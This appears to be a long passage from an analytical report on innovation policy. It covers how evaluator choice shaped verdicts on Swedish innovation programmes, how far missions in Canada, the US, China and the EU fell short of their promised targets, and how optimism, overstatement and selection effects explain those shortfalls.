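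Some local governments were slow to change their policies. In November 2021, the city of Sanya announced new subsidies of up to 5,000 yuan for each invention patent granted in China and up to 50,000 yuan for each one granted abroad (National Law Review, 2021).

The total for high-value patents kept growing during the phase-out and beat its 2025 target by a third, reaching 16 per 10,000 people. That is about 2.2 million patents, roughly four times the number of invention patents granted in 2020, so this total too must be a count of patents held. The number of patents held can rise even while new filings fall, so it is a poor guide to whether the correction worked. A better test would compare the number of patents filed and the breadth of their claims for firms in provinces that stopped paying early and similar firms in provinces that stopped late.

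## Who evaluates Sweden's innovation programmes

A government agency that chooses who evaluates its programmes faces a temptation to pay for evidence of its own success, as Chinese provinces did when they paid for patents and then used the number of patents to show how innovative they were. Canada's innovation department hired EY to assess its clusters, and the European Commission evaluated Horizon 2020 itself. In Sweden, researchers and auditors have studied many evaluations together, so we can see how verdicts vary with the evaluator.

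The Swedish state spends more than €1 billion a year on innovation grants, mostly through a few self-governing agencies. They include the innovation agency Vinnova, the Swedish Energy Agency, and Tillväxtverket, which supports business and regional growth. These agencies often hire consultants to evaluate their programmes. The National Audit Office and an expert agency called Growth Analysis (Tillväxtanalys) also evaluate them. Both are public bodies that run no innovation programmes themselves.

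### The verdicts of 110 evaluations

Collin, Sandström and Wennberg (2022), in *Evaluating Evaluations of Innovation Policy*, analysed 110 Swedish evaluations from 2005 to 2019. An earlier Swedish article by Collin, Sandström and Wennberg (2021), in *Utvärderingar av näringspolitik*, describes the selection in more detail. They drew the 110 at random from 241 evaluations on the agencies' websites. (The article gives the period as 2009 to 2019, although the counts of verdicts are identical.)

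Two research assistants, supervised by two researchers, coded each verdict and consulted an outside coder when unsure. They coded an evaluation as positive if it was mostly favourable with only marginal criticisms, and as negative if it was mostly unfavourable. They coded it as neutral if it contained about as much praise as criticism, or if it concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the programme had had an effect. A careful evaluation based on poor data would therefore often be coded as neutral.

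| Evaluator | Evaluations | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Estimated a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 56 | 45 (80%) | 11 (20%) | 0 | 1 |
| Audit and evaluation agencies | 31 | 11 (35%) | 15 (48%) | 5 (16%) | 9 |
| Researchers | 15 | 7 (47%) | 7 (47%) | 1 (7%) | 1 |
| Agencies evaluating themselves | 8 | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 67 (61%) | 37 (34%) | 6 (5.5%) | 11 |

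Consultants and audit agencies wrote 87 of these evaluations, 31 of which came from audit agencies. Five of the 87 were negative, and audit agencies wrote all five. If negative verdicts were unrelated to who wrote the evaluation, the chance of all five coming from audit agencies would be about 0.5 per cent (31/87 × 30/86 × 29/85 × 28/84 × 27/83).

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but five verdicts are very few. If consultants gave negative verdicts 5 per cent of the time, there would be a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 56 evaluations (0.95⁵⁶). The gap in positive verdicts, 80 per cent against 35, is based on many more cases.

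### Why the gap does not prove bias

The two groups may have evaluated different programmes. Collin and colleagues acknowledge that agencies might hire consultants to evaluate programmes they already know have gone well. Growth Analysis chooses 75 to 80 per cent of its subjects itself and may pick those where it expects problems. Audit agencies also have an incentive to find faults, because this helps to justify their existence.

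The evaluators may also have asked different questions. Many of the 110 were mid-term evaluations, which check whether a programme's procedures suit its goals. A programme can pass such a check without making any firm more innovative.

The evaluators' methods differed. Audit agencies estimated a counterfactual in 9 of their 31 evaluations, and consultants in only 1 of 56. But Collin and colleagues conclude that methods do not explain the gap, based on a regression that controls for the method, the type of data, the kind of programme and whether the programme had finished. In the regression, the odds of a positive verdict were nine times as high for consultants as for agencies evaluating themselves. If a self-evaluation had an even chance of being positive, a comparable evaluation by consultants would have a 90 per cent chance.

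That estimate is shaky, because the baseline consists of eight self-evaluations, and one counterfactual study by consultants says almost nothing about how they would judge programmes if they used that method more often. The regression also fits badly with the idea that weak methods produce flattering verdicts. Purely qualitative evaluations, such as those based on interviews, were less likely to be positive than those that mixed methods. (The chapter's text says the opposite of its own table on this point, but the Swedish article agrees with the table.)

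A simpler calculation supports Collin and colleagues better than their regression does. Without the counterfactual studies, at most 11 of the audit agencies' 22 evaluations (50 per cent) can be positive, compared with at least 44 of the consultants' 55 (80 per cent). Counterfactual methods therefore can't explain the whole gap in positive verdicts. They could explain all five negative verdicts, because the published counts don't show which methods those evaluations used.

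Collin and colleagues think the most likely explanation is commercial. Consultancies compete for contracts from the agencies they evaluate, and could lose the next one if they write a harsh report. Sweden is also a small country, where people move between the agencies and the firms that evaluate them. In preliminary research, Collin and colleagues came across consultants who had won contracts partly through such connections. The explanation is plausible, but to test it properly, agencies would have to randomly assign similar programmes to evaluators they had hired and evaluators they had not.

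### The audit of 37 evaluations

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Industrial policy outcome evaluations* (2020) examined the quality of evaluations rather than their conclusions. The auditors applied three increasingly strict tests to 37 evaluations from 2015 to 2018. They checked first whether the evaluator had made any comparison with another group or an earlier period, then whether the evaluator had given reasons for the assumptions behind the comparison, and finally whether those reasons were good enough to support a claim about effects.

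The full Swedish version, Riksrevisionen's *Effektutvärderingar av näringspolitiken* (2020), gives the results for each body, including four studies for Almi, a state-owned company that lends to and advises small firms.

| Body responsible | Evaluations | Made a comparison | Gave reasons | Gave good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Analysis | 13 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Tillväxtverket | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
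| Vinnova | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Almi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 19 | 12 | 2 |

Most of the evaluations for Tillväxtverket and Vinnova failed even the first test, which the auditors had deliberately made easy. The evaluators had typically interviewed firms that received support and asked whether the support had helped. The firms couldn't know how they would have done without the money, and they might have overstated its benefits in the hope of getting more.

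Only 2 of the 37 evaluations passed every test, but that share cannot be generalised to all Swedish evaluations. The auditors included only evaluations that claimed to show an effect, which were a small minority of each agency's reports. They left out several in which Growth Analysis compared firms but warned readers not to treat the difference as an effect. One of the two that passed was an experiment that used fictitious applications to test whether officials treated men and women differently when awarding business support, not whether the support helped firms.

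The audit weakens the case against consultants in particular. They took part in 19 of the evaluations for Tillväxtverket and Vinnova, and only two of those made a comparison. But none of the five evaluations that Tillväxtverket carried out alone, or that either agency carried out with academics, made one. The auditors drew no conclusion from the difference because the group was so small and consultants also worked on some of its evaluations. Still, the pattern suggests that what an agency asks for may matter as much as whom it hires. Independence did not guarantee quality either, since 11 of the 13 evaluations from Growth Analysis failed the third test.

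Almi and the government also presented weak evidence as stronger than it was. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, compared Almi's clients with other firms every year in a report called an "effect measurement". It never claimed in these reports to show effects, and its tables suggested that the two groups had been on different trends beforehand. Almi nevertheless presented the results as its effect on firms' growth, and the government cited them as "growth effects" in five consecutive budget bills. Statistics Sweden told the auditors that it should have chosen another title.

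The government accepted part of the criticism, but in its reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om effektutvärderingar av näringspolitiken* (Regeringen, 2021), it disagreed that one kind of method is preferable to others. It argued that many programmes are part of a wider process of change, and that evaluators can sometimes assess them better by tracing each step from the support to its intended result. This can show where a programme broke down, but not what would have happened without the support. The government also gave Growth Analysis another 2 million kronor (about €0.2 million) for 2021, partly for more evaluations of effects.

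### What the agencies tell the government

An agency also decides which evaluations to mention in its annual report. Swedish rules require the report to give a fair picture of the agency's results, and the government uses it when setting budgets. In *A Public Choice Perspective on Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, Björnemalm, Sandström and Åkesson (2024) examined 33 annual reports by Vinnova, the Energy Agency and Tillväxtverket, covering 2010 to 2020. They found 654 mentions of evaluations of the agencies' work. Three people coded the tone of each mention, and the majority decided any disagreement.

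The mentions were 84 per cent positive, 12 per cent neutral and 4 per cent negative. Vinnova's were 92 per cent positive. Only 12 of the 654 mentions included a reference, so readers would usually have had trouble finding the original evaluation.

A later report by the Swedish research foundation Entreprenörskapsforum (2024) compared the 84 per cent with the 61 per cent of evaluations that Collin and colleagues had coded as positive. The gap suggests that agencies prefer to mention good news. If agencies always repeated an evaluation's verdict when they mentioned it, they would have to mention each positive evaluation about 3.4 times as often as each of the others to turn 61 per cent into 84.

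But the 61 per cent includes evaluations by the audit agencies, and an annual report may deal mainly with evaluations that the agency commissioned or wrote. Of the 64 evaluations by consultants or the agencies themselves, 49 (77 per cent) were positive. If that is the base rate, the agencies would need to mention positive evaluations only 1.6 times as often as others. Much of the apparent selection could therefore happen when an agency chooses an evaluator, before anyone writes the annual report, or when it leaves out the work of evaluators it did not choose.

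The two percentages also measure different things, because Collin and colleagues coded whole evaluations while Björnemalm and colleagues coded individual passages. A lukewarm evaluation usually contains some praise that an agency can quote accurately, and an agency can mention one very positive evaluation several times. To measure selective citation, researchers would have to trace each mention to its source and compare the two, which the lack of references makes very difficult.

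(Björnemalm and colleagues also reproduce the earlier verdicts incorrectly. They give the positive share as 73 per cent for consultants and 51 per cent for audit agencies, but those shares do not add up to the 67 positive evaluations in the original study.)

Individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. In 2014, Vinnova and Ratio, an institute working for Growth Analysis, each evaluated Forska & Väx, one of Vinnova's support programmes. Ratio's researchers found no significant effect on growth or employment. Vinnova wrote in its annual report that they had measured too soon after the projects ended, and that its investments had returned more than they cost. The point about timing is reasonable, but Vinnova did not raise it about its own favourable result in the passages that Björnemalm and colleagues quote.

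Another annual report stated that start-ups in Vinnova's VINN NU programme had increased their turnover 19-fold on average. A start-up with hardly any sales can do that by finding a few customers, so the figure is weak evidence of the grants' effect. Vinnova also reported that these firms had grown more than a control group, but other evaluators found no discernible effect. According to Björnemalm and colleagues, the agencies' annual reports hardly mentioned such critical studies.

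### The critics have a position too

Christian Sandström, a critic of mission-oriented policy, co-wrote both studies. He and Karl Wennberg, another co-author, edited *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State*, the book in which the study of 110 evaluations appeared. Sandström, Wennberg and Elias Collin all have ties to Ratio, whose researchers produced the unfavourable evaluation of Forska & Väx.

Both studies draw on public choice theory, which assumes that officials, like people in business, pursue their own interests, such as larger budgets. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist and leading advocate of missions, objects that the theory's supporters assumed this without evidence. The annual reports are consistent with the theory, but they would probably look much the same if officials sincerely believed in their programmes. Björnemalm and colleagues concede that companies' annual reports are flattering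 too.

Collin and colleagues' views could have influenced the coding, particularly the line between positive and neutral. They do not report hiding the evaluators' names from the coders, a simple precaution. However, the National Audit Office used its own criteria and also found that evaluators often claimed effects without good evidence.

### Twelve-year programmes and participants' opinions

Sweden's strategic innovation programmes were among its closest equivalents to missions. Vinnova, the Energy Agency and the research funder Formas supported coalitions of firms, universities and public bodies for up to 12 years, with aims that included sustainability and competitiveness. Consultants evaluated the programmes repeatedly while they were running.

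Growth Analysis (Tillväxtanalys) reviewed these evaluations in *Transformative innovation programs* and found them to be good studies of how the programmes were run. Officials had used them to adjust programmes and plan new ones. But the evaluators had relied mainly on participants' opinions when they concluded that the programmes had achieved their intended effects. Growth Analysis considered the evaluations an unreliable basis for reporting to parliament and warned that they could mislead.

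It found that nobody had shown the programmes worked, not that they had failed. Vinnova was more confident in its *Nine year evaluation of strategic innovation programs shows clear effects*. Yet it reported on the same page that most project results still needed significant development and testing before they could become commercial products. Prototypes after nine years may be respectable progress, but they are outputs rather than impacts.

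Sweco was one of the consultancies behind the favourable evaluations. Years earlier, its subsidiary Sweco Eurofutures had reviewed some of Vinnova's impact studies from 2008 to 2010 for another agency, Growth Analysis (Tillväxtanalys). Growth Analysis' *What can we learn from impact studies?* reports that the reviewers concluded the studies had looked for positive impacts instead of examining the programmes neutrally, and had drawn far-reaching conclusions from weak evidence. This is only one example, and the two assignments were different, but it shows that consultants can be blunt about an agency's claims when that agency is not their client.

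### The case for evaluating a programme while it runs

Many evaluators would say these critics are applying the wrong standard. Resende Haddad, Wise and Arnold (2024), in *When theory meets practice in transformative innovation policy evaluation*, distinguish summative evaluation, which holds a programme to account, from formative evaluation, which helps its managers improve it. They argue that programmes meant to change whole systems, such as transport or energy, need more formative evaluation. A summative evaluation after 12 years comes too late to correct a programme's problems.

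Participants are often the best source for an evaluation meant to improve a programme. If small firms are dropping out because the paperwork takes too long, they can tell an evaluator in the third year, and the agency can simplify the forms. A comparison of sales ten years later might show that the programme had failed, but not why. Programme staff may also speak more openly about mistakes if the evaluator's report will not determine their budget.

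The advocates have interests as well. Erik Arnold, one of the three, works for Technopolis, a consultancy that sells such evaluations. Its Swedish branch evaluated some of the individual strategic innovation programmes and then produced the overall assessment, *Meta evaluation of the Swedish strategic innovation programmes* (Åström, 2024). That is no reason to dismiss the advocates' argument, and Collin and colleagues accept much of it. They want agencies to keep learning from their own evaluations but leave judgements about effects to independent bodies.

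Problems arise when an agency uses one report for both purposes. An evaluator who has spent years advising a programme's managers knows it well, but is poorly placed to recommend closing it. Formative evaluation also seldom leads to such large decisions. Resende Haddad and colleagues cite a study of 25 European countries in which formative evaluations prompted only minor modifications, while most higher-level policy changes followed summative ones. A government that commissions only formative evaluations will probably get better-run programmes, but may never learn whether it should fund them.

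Collin and colleagues suggest that agencies should not know who is evaluating them, so that consultants don't have to fear losing future work. This would be hard to arrange in a small country where the evaluator has to interview the agency's staff. Having an independent body choose and pay the consultants would be easier, though the audit of Growth Analysis suggests that this body would also need better data.

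The agencies that run the programmes largely control whether those data exist, as Growth Analysis (Tillväxtanalys) pointed out in *Effektutvärdering för politikutveckling* (2024). The next test is Impact Innovation, which succeeded the strategic innovation programmes in 2024 and is due to run until 2040. Its evaluation plan, *Lärande genom uppföljning och utvärdering* (2024), emphasises learning and helping the programmes develop, but it also includes an assessment of whether they have contributed to change. Growth Analysis wanted the government to treat Impact Innovation's five programmes as pilots until there was stronger evidence that they were cost-effective. It also advised the agencies to define their goals and record how they choose whom to support. Without such records from the early years, evaluators in 2040 will struggle to find a fair comparison group and may again have to rely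 on asking participants.

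## How large the shortfalls are across the cases, and why

The delivery ratio ranges from about 0.1 to 1.5 among the programmes in Canada, the United States and China that set a numerical target and a deadline. The table lists each programme's best-known promise, although several sponsors also made more cautious ones.

| Programme and promise | Deadline | Result | Delivery ratio | Kind of check | Evaluator |
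|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's superclusters: C$50 billion of GDP | 2028 | C$7.4 billion, partly forecast | 0.15 | Economic model | EY, hired by the government |
| Canada's superclusters: 50,000 jobs | 2028 | 5,791 to 76,262, depending on the definition | 0.12 to 1.53 | Economic model | EY, hired by the government |
| French, London and Belgian clusters: stronger firms | None | More research in France; clear productivity gains only in Flanders | None | Comparison groups | Mostly academics |
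| Horizon 2020: EU GDP just under 1% higher | 2030 | About 0.1% a year on average to 2040, partly forecast | None, as the periods differ | Economic model | European Commission |
| Human Brain Project: simulate the brain cell by cell | 2023 | No simulation | Not met | Expert review | Panel chosen by the Commission |
| National Cancer Institute: halve the death rate | 2000 | By 2006, at most 21% lower for men and 12% for women | At most 0.42 and 0.24 | Death records | Cancer researchers |
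| American Cancer Society: halve the death rate | 2015 | 26% lower | 0.52 | Death records | The charity itself |
| SunShot: solar plants at $1 per watt | 2020 | $0.92 in 2017 | 1.03 | Cost model | The department's own laboratory |
| Operation Warp Speed: 300 million doses | January 2021 | 63.7 million | 0.21 | Audit | Congress's audit office |
| China: research spending at 2.5% of GDP | 2020 | About 2.4% | 0.96 | Official statistics | Chinese government |
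| China: 12 invention patents per 10,000 people | 2020 | 15.8 | 1.32 | Official statistics | Chinese government |
| Sweden's strategic innovation programmes: sustainability and competitiveness | Up to 12 years | Participants reported benefits | None | Mainly participants' opinions | Consultants |

Which promise the results are measured against matters most for the Human Brain Project. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compare results with the forecast officials used when they decided to go ahead, because later revisions cannot have influenced that decision. They take this rule from a 1990 study of American urban railways. By that rule, the project should be judged more by its 2012 proposal than by its director's speeches, and it did build the computing infrastructure it proposed.

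Ranking or averaging these programmes' ratios would be misleading because they measure different things. China's 0.96 compares levels of research spending, whereas the American Cancer Society's 0.52 compares falls in the death rate. Comparing the death rates themselves would give the Society 0.68, because the target was 50 per cent of the 1990 rate and the result was 74 per cent. The ratios also rest on different kinds of evidence, from economic models to death records.

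None of the ratios subtracts what would have happened without the programme. Economists estimated this counterfactual for the French, British and Belgian clusters, but those governments had not promised a specific number, so no row has both a delivery ratio and a comparison group. All the ratios above 1 rely on data from the sponsors or the organisations they funded. That fits the Swedish evidence on evaluators, although the American Cancer Society also reported its own result and had missed its target by half.

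The table shows that large shortfalls happen but not how often, because the programmes in it are not a random sample. The Human Brain Project is famous partly because neuroscientists protested against it, and SunShot partly because it succeeded early. A programme that delivered 80 per cent of its promise without controversy would probably attract less research.

Flyvbjerg and Bester's construction sample is much larger, covering 2,062 public investments in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. Benefits, usually measured in the first year of use, averaged 94 per cent of the forecast overall, but only 66 per cent for railways and 42 per cent for rapid bus lines. Costs overran by an average of 24 per cent for roads and 85 per cent for dams. On a typical railway, costs were 40 per cent over the estimate, so the ratio of benefits to costs was roughly half the forecast (0.66 ÷ 1.40 = 0.47).

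Average benefits of 94 per cent of forecast compare well with most of the research programmes, but a bridge's first-year traffic is much easier to forecast than GDP ten years ahead. Research programmes also tend to have fixed budgets, so optimism is more likely to lead to missing results than to extra costs.

### Optimism and salesmanship

One cause of bad forecasts is what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the "planning fallacy", in which people planning a project think about its particular steps and neglect what happened to similar projects. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a building that opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is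 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The National Cancer Institute's goal for 2000 fits this description well, because it depended on several separate improvements arriving on schedule. Missing one would have prevented only part of the promised fall in cancer mortality, but several ran late. The institute's own staff and advisers seem to have believed in the plan at first, which also suggests that the mistake was sincere.

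Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, thinks deliberate overstatement is a bigger problem than sincere mistakes. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013) tested several explanations against the costs of 258 transport projects and the traffic forecasts for 208. Nine in ten projects went over budget, and nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. Flyvbjerg argued that honest technical errors would fall more evenly above and below the actual figures and would shrink as methods improved, yet cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. He accepted that the planning fallacy could produce one-sided errors, but most of the experiments behind it used simple tasks outside professional life, and he argued that a whole profession should have learned from decades of mistakes. He concluded that the remaining explanation was deliberate overstatement, which he calls lying. Promoters compete for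 scarce money, and the project that looks best on paper tends to win.

The argument about learning is weaker for research missions. A traffic forecaster can make dozens of forecasts and see how they turn out, but a minister may launch one mission and leave office long before the deadline, and often nobody evaluates the result. The planning fallacy could easily persist under those conditions.

The differences between what sponsors told different audiences are better evidence of salesmanship, since someone who sincerely believes a forecast would presumably give the same one to everybody. The Human Brain Project's written proposal gave no date for emulating the brain, while its director spoke of a simulation within a decade. In Canada, one consortium promised 160,000 jobs in its bid for funding, and officials cut that to 4,500. Some of the gap may be innocent, though, because people write proposals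 more carefully than they speak.

Incentives also help to explain China's results. Chinese officials set targets on which their superiors would later judge them, and they did not have to outbid rivals to get the programme approved. They had less reason to promise too much, and their ratios are close to 1 or above it. The planning fallacy should have affected them as much as anyone. (Relabelled research and subsidised patents raised the results too, so modest targets are only part of the explanation.)

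Neither explanation covers every case. The Department of Energy had to ask Congress to fund SunShot, yet the programme's target turned out to be slightly too easy. The American Cancer Society was not bidding for a government programme and still achieved only half its goal, although an inspiring target may help a charity raise donations. Flyvbjerg proposed in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) that bias comes mainly from honest optimism in small projects and mainly from politics in big ones. Nearly all the cases here are big and political, so they cannot test his proposal.

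Honest error about uncertain technology explains only some of the variation in results. If it were the main cause of the shortfalls, the programmes with the least proven technology should have done worst. Warp Speed relied partly on unproven kinds of vaccine, yet its shortfall came from manufacturing. Canada's clusters and the cancer goal relied much more on existing methods and fell far short. Uncertainty can also help a sponsor, as the collapse in Chinese panel prices helped SunShot. Honest error therefore does not by itself explain why programmes fall short of their promises more often than they exceed them.

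### Choosing the proposals that promise most

Honest error can explain repeated shortfalls when funders choose between proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), replying to Flyvbjerg in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, wrote that even if forecasts are unbiased, the chosen projects will fall short of them on average when funders favour those with the best forecasts. Some proposals look excellent only because their sponsors happened to overestimate them, and these are overrepresented among the winners.

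A small model gives the size of the effect. A proposal's true value, X, has mean m and variance v across all proposals. Its projection is P = X + E, where the error E is independent of X and has variance e. The error averages zero, so projections are right on average.

A funder sees P and wants to know what X to expect. If X and E both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the answer is a straight line that passes through the average of both quantities, which is m. (For other distributions, the same line is the best straight-line estimate.) Its slope is the covariance of X and P, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of P:

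- The covariance of X and P is v, because P contains X and the error is independent of X.
- The variance of P is v + e, because the variances of independent quantities add up.

The slope is therefore v/(v + e), and the expected true value is:

m + (v/(v + e))(P − m)

Take m = 2, v = 1 and e = 3. A proposal that promises 10 has an expected value of 2 + (1/4)(10 − 2) = 4, so on average it will deliver 40 per cent of its promise, even though nobody lied and the forecasts as a whole are unbiased.

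| Projection | Expected true value | Expected delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

With these numbers, a projection of 10 would be extremely rare, but about one proposal in 44 would promise 6 or more. A project that promises 6 would deliver 3 on average. Proposals with below-average projections would tend to deliver more than they promise, but funders seldom pick them, so this is rarely observed.

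Kahneman and Tversky had reached the same conclusion by considering how forecasters should make predictions. An editor who loves a manuscript tends to predict top sales. A better prediction lies between that one and the average for similar books, and it should be closer to the average when sales are less predictable. In the formula, predictability is v/(v + e).

Eliasson and Fosgerau proved a more general version, in which forecasts need only have some influence on the choice. They then estimated how large the effect might be, using 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official estimates as true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 proposals that now seemed to offer the most benefit per krona. With errors of about 30 per cent (one standard deviation), the forecasts for the chosen projects overstated benefits by about 15 per cent and understated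 costs by a similar amount. With errors of 50 per cent, the figure was about 30 per cent. The effect was larger when fewer proposals could be chosen.

Selection on this scale could produce the average cost overruns of up to 50 per cent that earlier studies had found. Eliasson and Fosgerau accepted that promoters sometimes deceive, but said that shortfalls don't prove deception. Flyvbjerg and Bester later acknowledged that selection might affect their data too.

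One of Flyvbjerg's results doesn't fit this explanation well. Traffic on new roads was on average 9.5 per cent higher than forecast, whereas rail passenger numbers were about half the forecast. If officials had chosen roads by their forecasts, traffic on them should have fallen short of forecast too. Perhaps officials didn't choose them that way, since studies disagree about whether estimated benefits and costs affect which transport projects governments build.

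Selection probably contributed to the Human Brain Project's shortfall, because the Commission picked two winners from six finalists and may have rewarded ambition. It is a poor explanation for the shortfalls in the cancer goals, Warp Speed's dose target or China's targets, because nobody chose these from competing targets.

It also cannot easily explain Canada's GDP forecast. In the formula, the expected delivery ratio of an above-average proposal cannot fall below v/(v + e) if the average proposal has some value. A ratio of 0.15 would therefore require the errors to have at least 5.7 times the variance of the true values. Forecasts with errors that large would be nearly useless for choosing between clusters. A simpler explanation is that the forecast was inflated from the start, since anyone could have checked the multiplier it required.

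### Correcting a forecast with past results

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, requires British officials to correct for optimism bias at the outset by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on past forecast errors at their own organisation or similar ones, and can shrink it as they identify and reduce a project's specific risks.

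Public bodies without such records can use the Treasury's generic percentages. But *Green Book supplementary guidance* gives those percentages for cost and time, whereas a research programme with a fixed budget mostly needs to correct its estimated benefits.

Another Treasury rule would have changed the Canadian debate more. Officials comparing options cannot count multiplier effects as benefits, because almost any public spending produces them. They should not count changes in GDP either. Most of the GDP that EY credited to the superclusters came from spending by the government and its partners, so it would not count as a benefit. The Treasury does allow GDP in the wider research behind a policy, so a minister could still mention it when explaining why a programme exists.

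Corrections do not remove the selection effect. As Eliasson and Fosgerau pointed out, cutting every proposal's benefits by the same percentage leaves their order unchanged, so the same ones win, although the funder can budget more realistically. Requiring a higher forecast return increases the average shortfall because it favours overestimated proposals even more, but it also makes the chosen projects better on average. A funder can therefore choose well and still see large shortfalls.

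A fuller correction is reference-class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar projects. It grew out of a procedure that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1977:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Find the average and the spread of their results.
3. Make an ordinary estimate for the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results before.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, further if past predictions were poor.

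The selection formula does the same thing with numbers. The values of m and v come from past results, e comes from past forecast errors, and P is the new projection. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg argued that basing forecasts directly on past outcomes avoids both honest optimism and deliberate overstatement. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that Britain and Denmark require this method for some public investments and that independent evaluations have found it accurate.

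Forecasting from similar past cases requires enough of them, and Kahneman and Tversky recognised that choosing them involves a compromise. For a new novel, the author's earlier books are the closest match, but there may be only two. There are many hardback novels, but most have little in common with the new one. Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions, such as when doctors would have an effective cure for leukaemia, had almost no useful comparison class.

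Missions are often more like the leukaemia question than the novel. The programmes in the table could serve as a reference class, but they would turn a promise of 10,000 jobs into a forecast of anywhere from about 1,200 to 15,300. Kahneman and Tversky suggested making different projects comparable by changing the unit, for example by predicting the percentage cost overrun instead of the cost. The delivery ratio does this for research programmes if their sponsors made a measurable promise and somebody recorded the result.

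Wider reviews suggest this is uncommon. Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, found 28 papers describing 49 missions around the world. Only 25 missions had a deadline, and sponsors had extended at least four of them. None of the papers included a cost-benefit analysis or considered other uses for the money.

Batbaatar and colleagues classified 29 of the missions as ongoing, 16 as successes and four as failures. Four in five of the finished missions therefore count as successes, but Batbaatar and colleagues think their collection overstates the true rate, because researchers tend to write about winners and agencies play down failures. Some of the successes, such as the green revolution in agriculture, may have become "missions" only when later scholars called them that. (Two of the researchers, Sandström and Wennberg, also worked on the critical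 Swedish studies, so it is notable that they warn against a result that favours missions.)

Among the cases studied, technological and agricultural missions succeeded more often than social or ecological ones. A partnership between Australia and Indonesia to protect forests failed, shrinking until it resembled a demonstration project. But a clear technical goal did not guarantee success. An American programme for high-speed passenger trains failed in the same years that Apollo succeeded.

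The OECD study of 101 net-zero missions, with 17 detailed case studies, found similar gaps. Many objectives lacked focus, and where missions had targets, these were often impossible to measure. Managers did not systematically use their plans to track progress, and evidence of impact was largely anecdotal. However, the study found that most missions had brought ministries, firms and researchers together better than ordinary innovation policy does, though transport and energy authorities had seldom committed much money. Most of the missions were only a few years old, so it was too early to expect large cuts in emissions. But they could already have set measurable targets, and without them these missions will be of little use as a reference class for later ones.

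### Missed projections and good returns

A programme can miss its projection and still be a good investment. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent higher than forecast and it made a profit. Some of that profit went to the neighbouring rail tunnel, which had cost more than twice its budget and could not pay for itself. But Flyvbjerg and Bester found that higher benefits failed to make up for cost overruns in 80 per cent of projects. A programme can also be worthwhile when its benefits fall short. One that promises $10 of benefits per dollar and delivers $3 has a delivery ratio of 0.3 but still returns three times what it cost.

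Recent estimates suggest that public research can often disappoint. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War to identify changes in research funding that were largely unexpected and apparently unrelated to the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years. Productivity rose gradually after increases in non-defence funding, and the effect became clear after about eight years. The results for defence research were inconclusive.

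The gain is expressed as a return on research capital, which is past research spending minus an allowance for knowledge going out of date. A 1 per cent increase in non-defence research capital is estimated to raise output directly by about 0.06 per cent. This capital has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly $1.54 to output each year (0.06 ÷ 0.039). The full range of estimates is $1.40 to $2.10, or an annual return of 140 to 210 per cent before deducting the value lost as knowledge goes out of date.

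Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, asked whether these returns could be so large, and compared them with other economists' estimates of 67 per cent for all American research and 55 per cent for private research. They suggest that public funding may earn higher returns because more of it goes to basic research, whose benefits spread more widely. That is plausible, but the gap is large enough to treat the higher estimates with caution.

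Even these returns would be too low to meet Canada's GDP forecast. At $2.10 a year for each dollar spent, with the knowledge losing 10 per cent of its value annually, ten years of gains come to about $14. That is more than the budget officer's highest multiplier of 8.82, so the officer may have been too pessimistic about research. But it is little more than half of the 25 required to meet the forecast, and it assumes that the gains begin at once. The superclusters also mostly fund applied projects in firms, which may spread fewer benefits than basic research.

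The Apollo programme is the opposite case. It kept its promise on time, but its economic return was modest. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied how the space race affected American manufacturing. NASA, the US space agency, may have given contracts to places that were about to grow anyway, so Kantor and Whalley needed a measure of space technology that did not depend on NASA's choices. They based this measure on declassified CIA reports on Soviet space research, then used patents to find which American counties and industries had specialised in similar technology before the space race.

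In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the study, Kantor said firms that received the money grew by about 35 to 50 per cent. But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and firms became bigger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The results were no better when Kantor and Whalley followed the economy to 1992. Kantor thinks this is because Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but produced little new basic knowledge.

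This is hard to reconcile with Fieldhouse and Mertens's findings, because NASA received most of the extra money in the non-defence budget increases they studied. They reply that Kantor and Whalley's method leaves out research in universities and in NASA's own laboratories, as well as ideas that spread across the whole country. Kantor and Whalley considered whether workers moving between regions could make the national effect differ from the local one, and concluded that it did not. But a discovery can benefit a firm 2,000 miles away without anyone moving, and a comparison between counties would miss that. A national study can capture that benefit, but it is harder to separate the effect of research from everything else that changed nationally at the same time.

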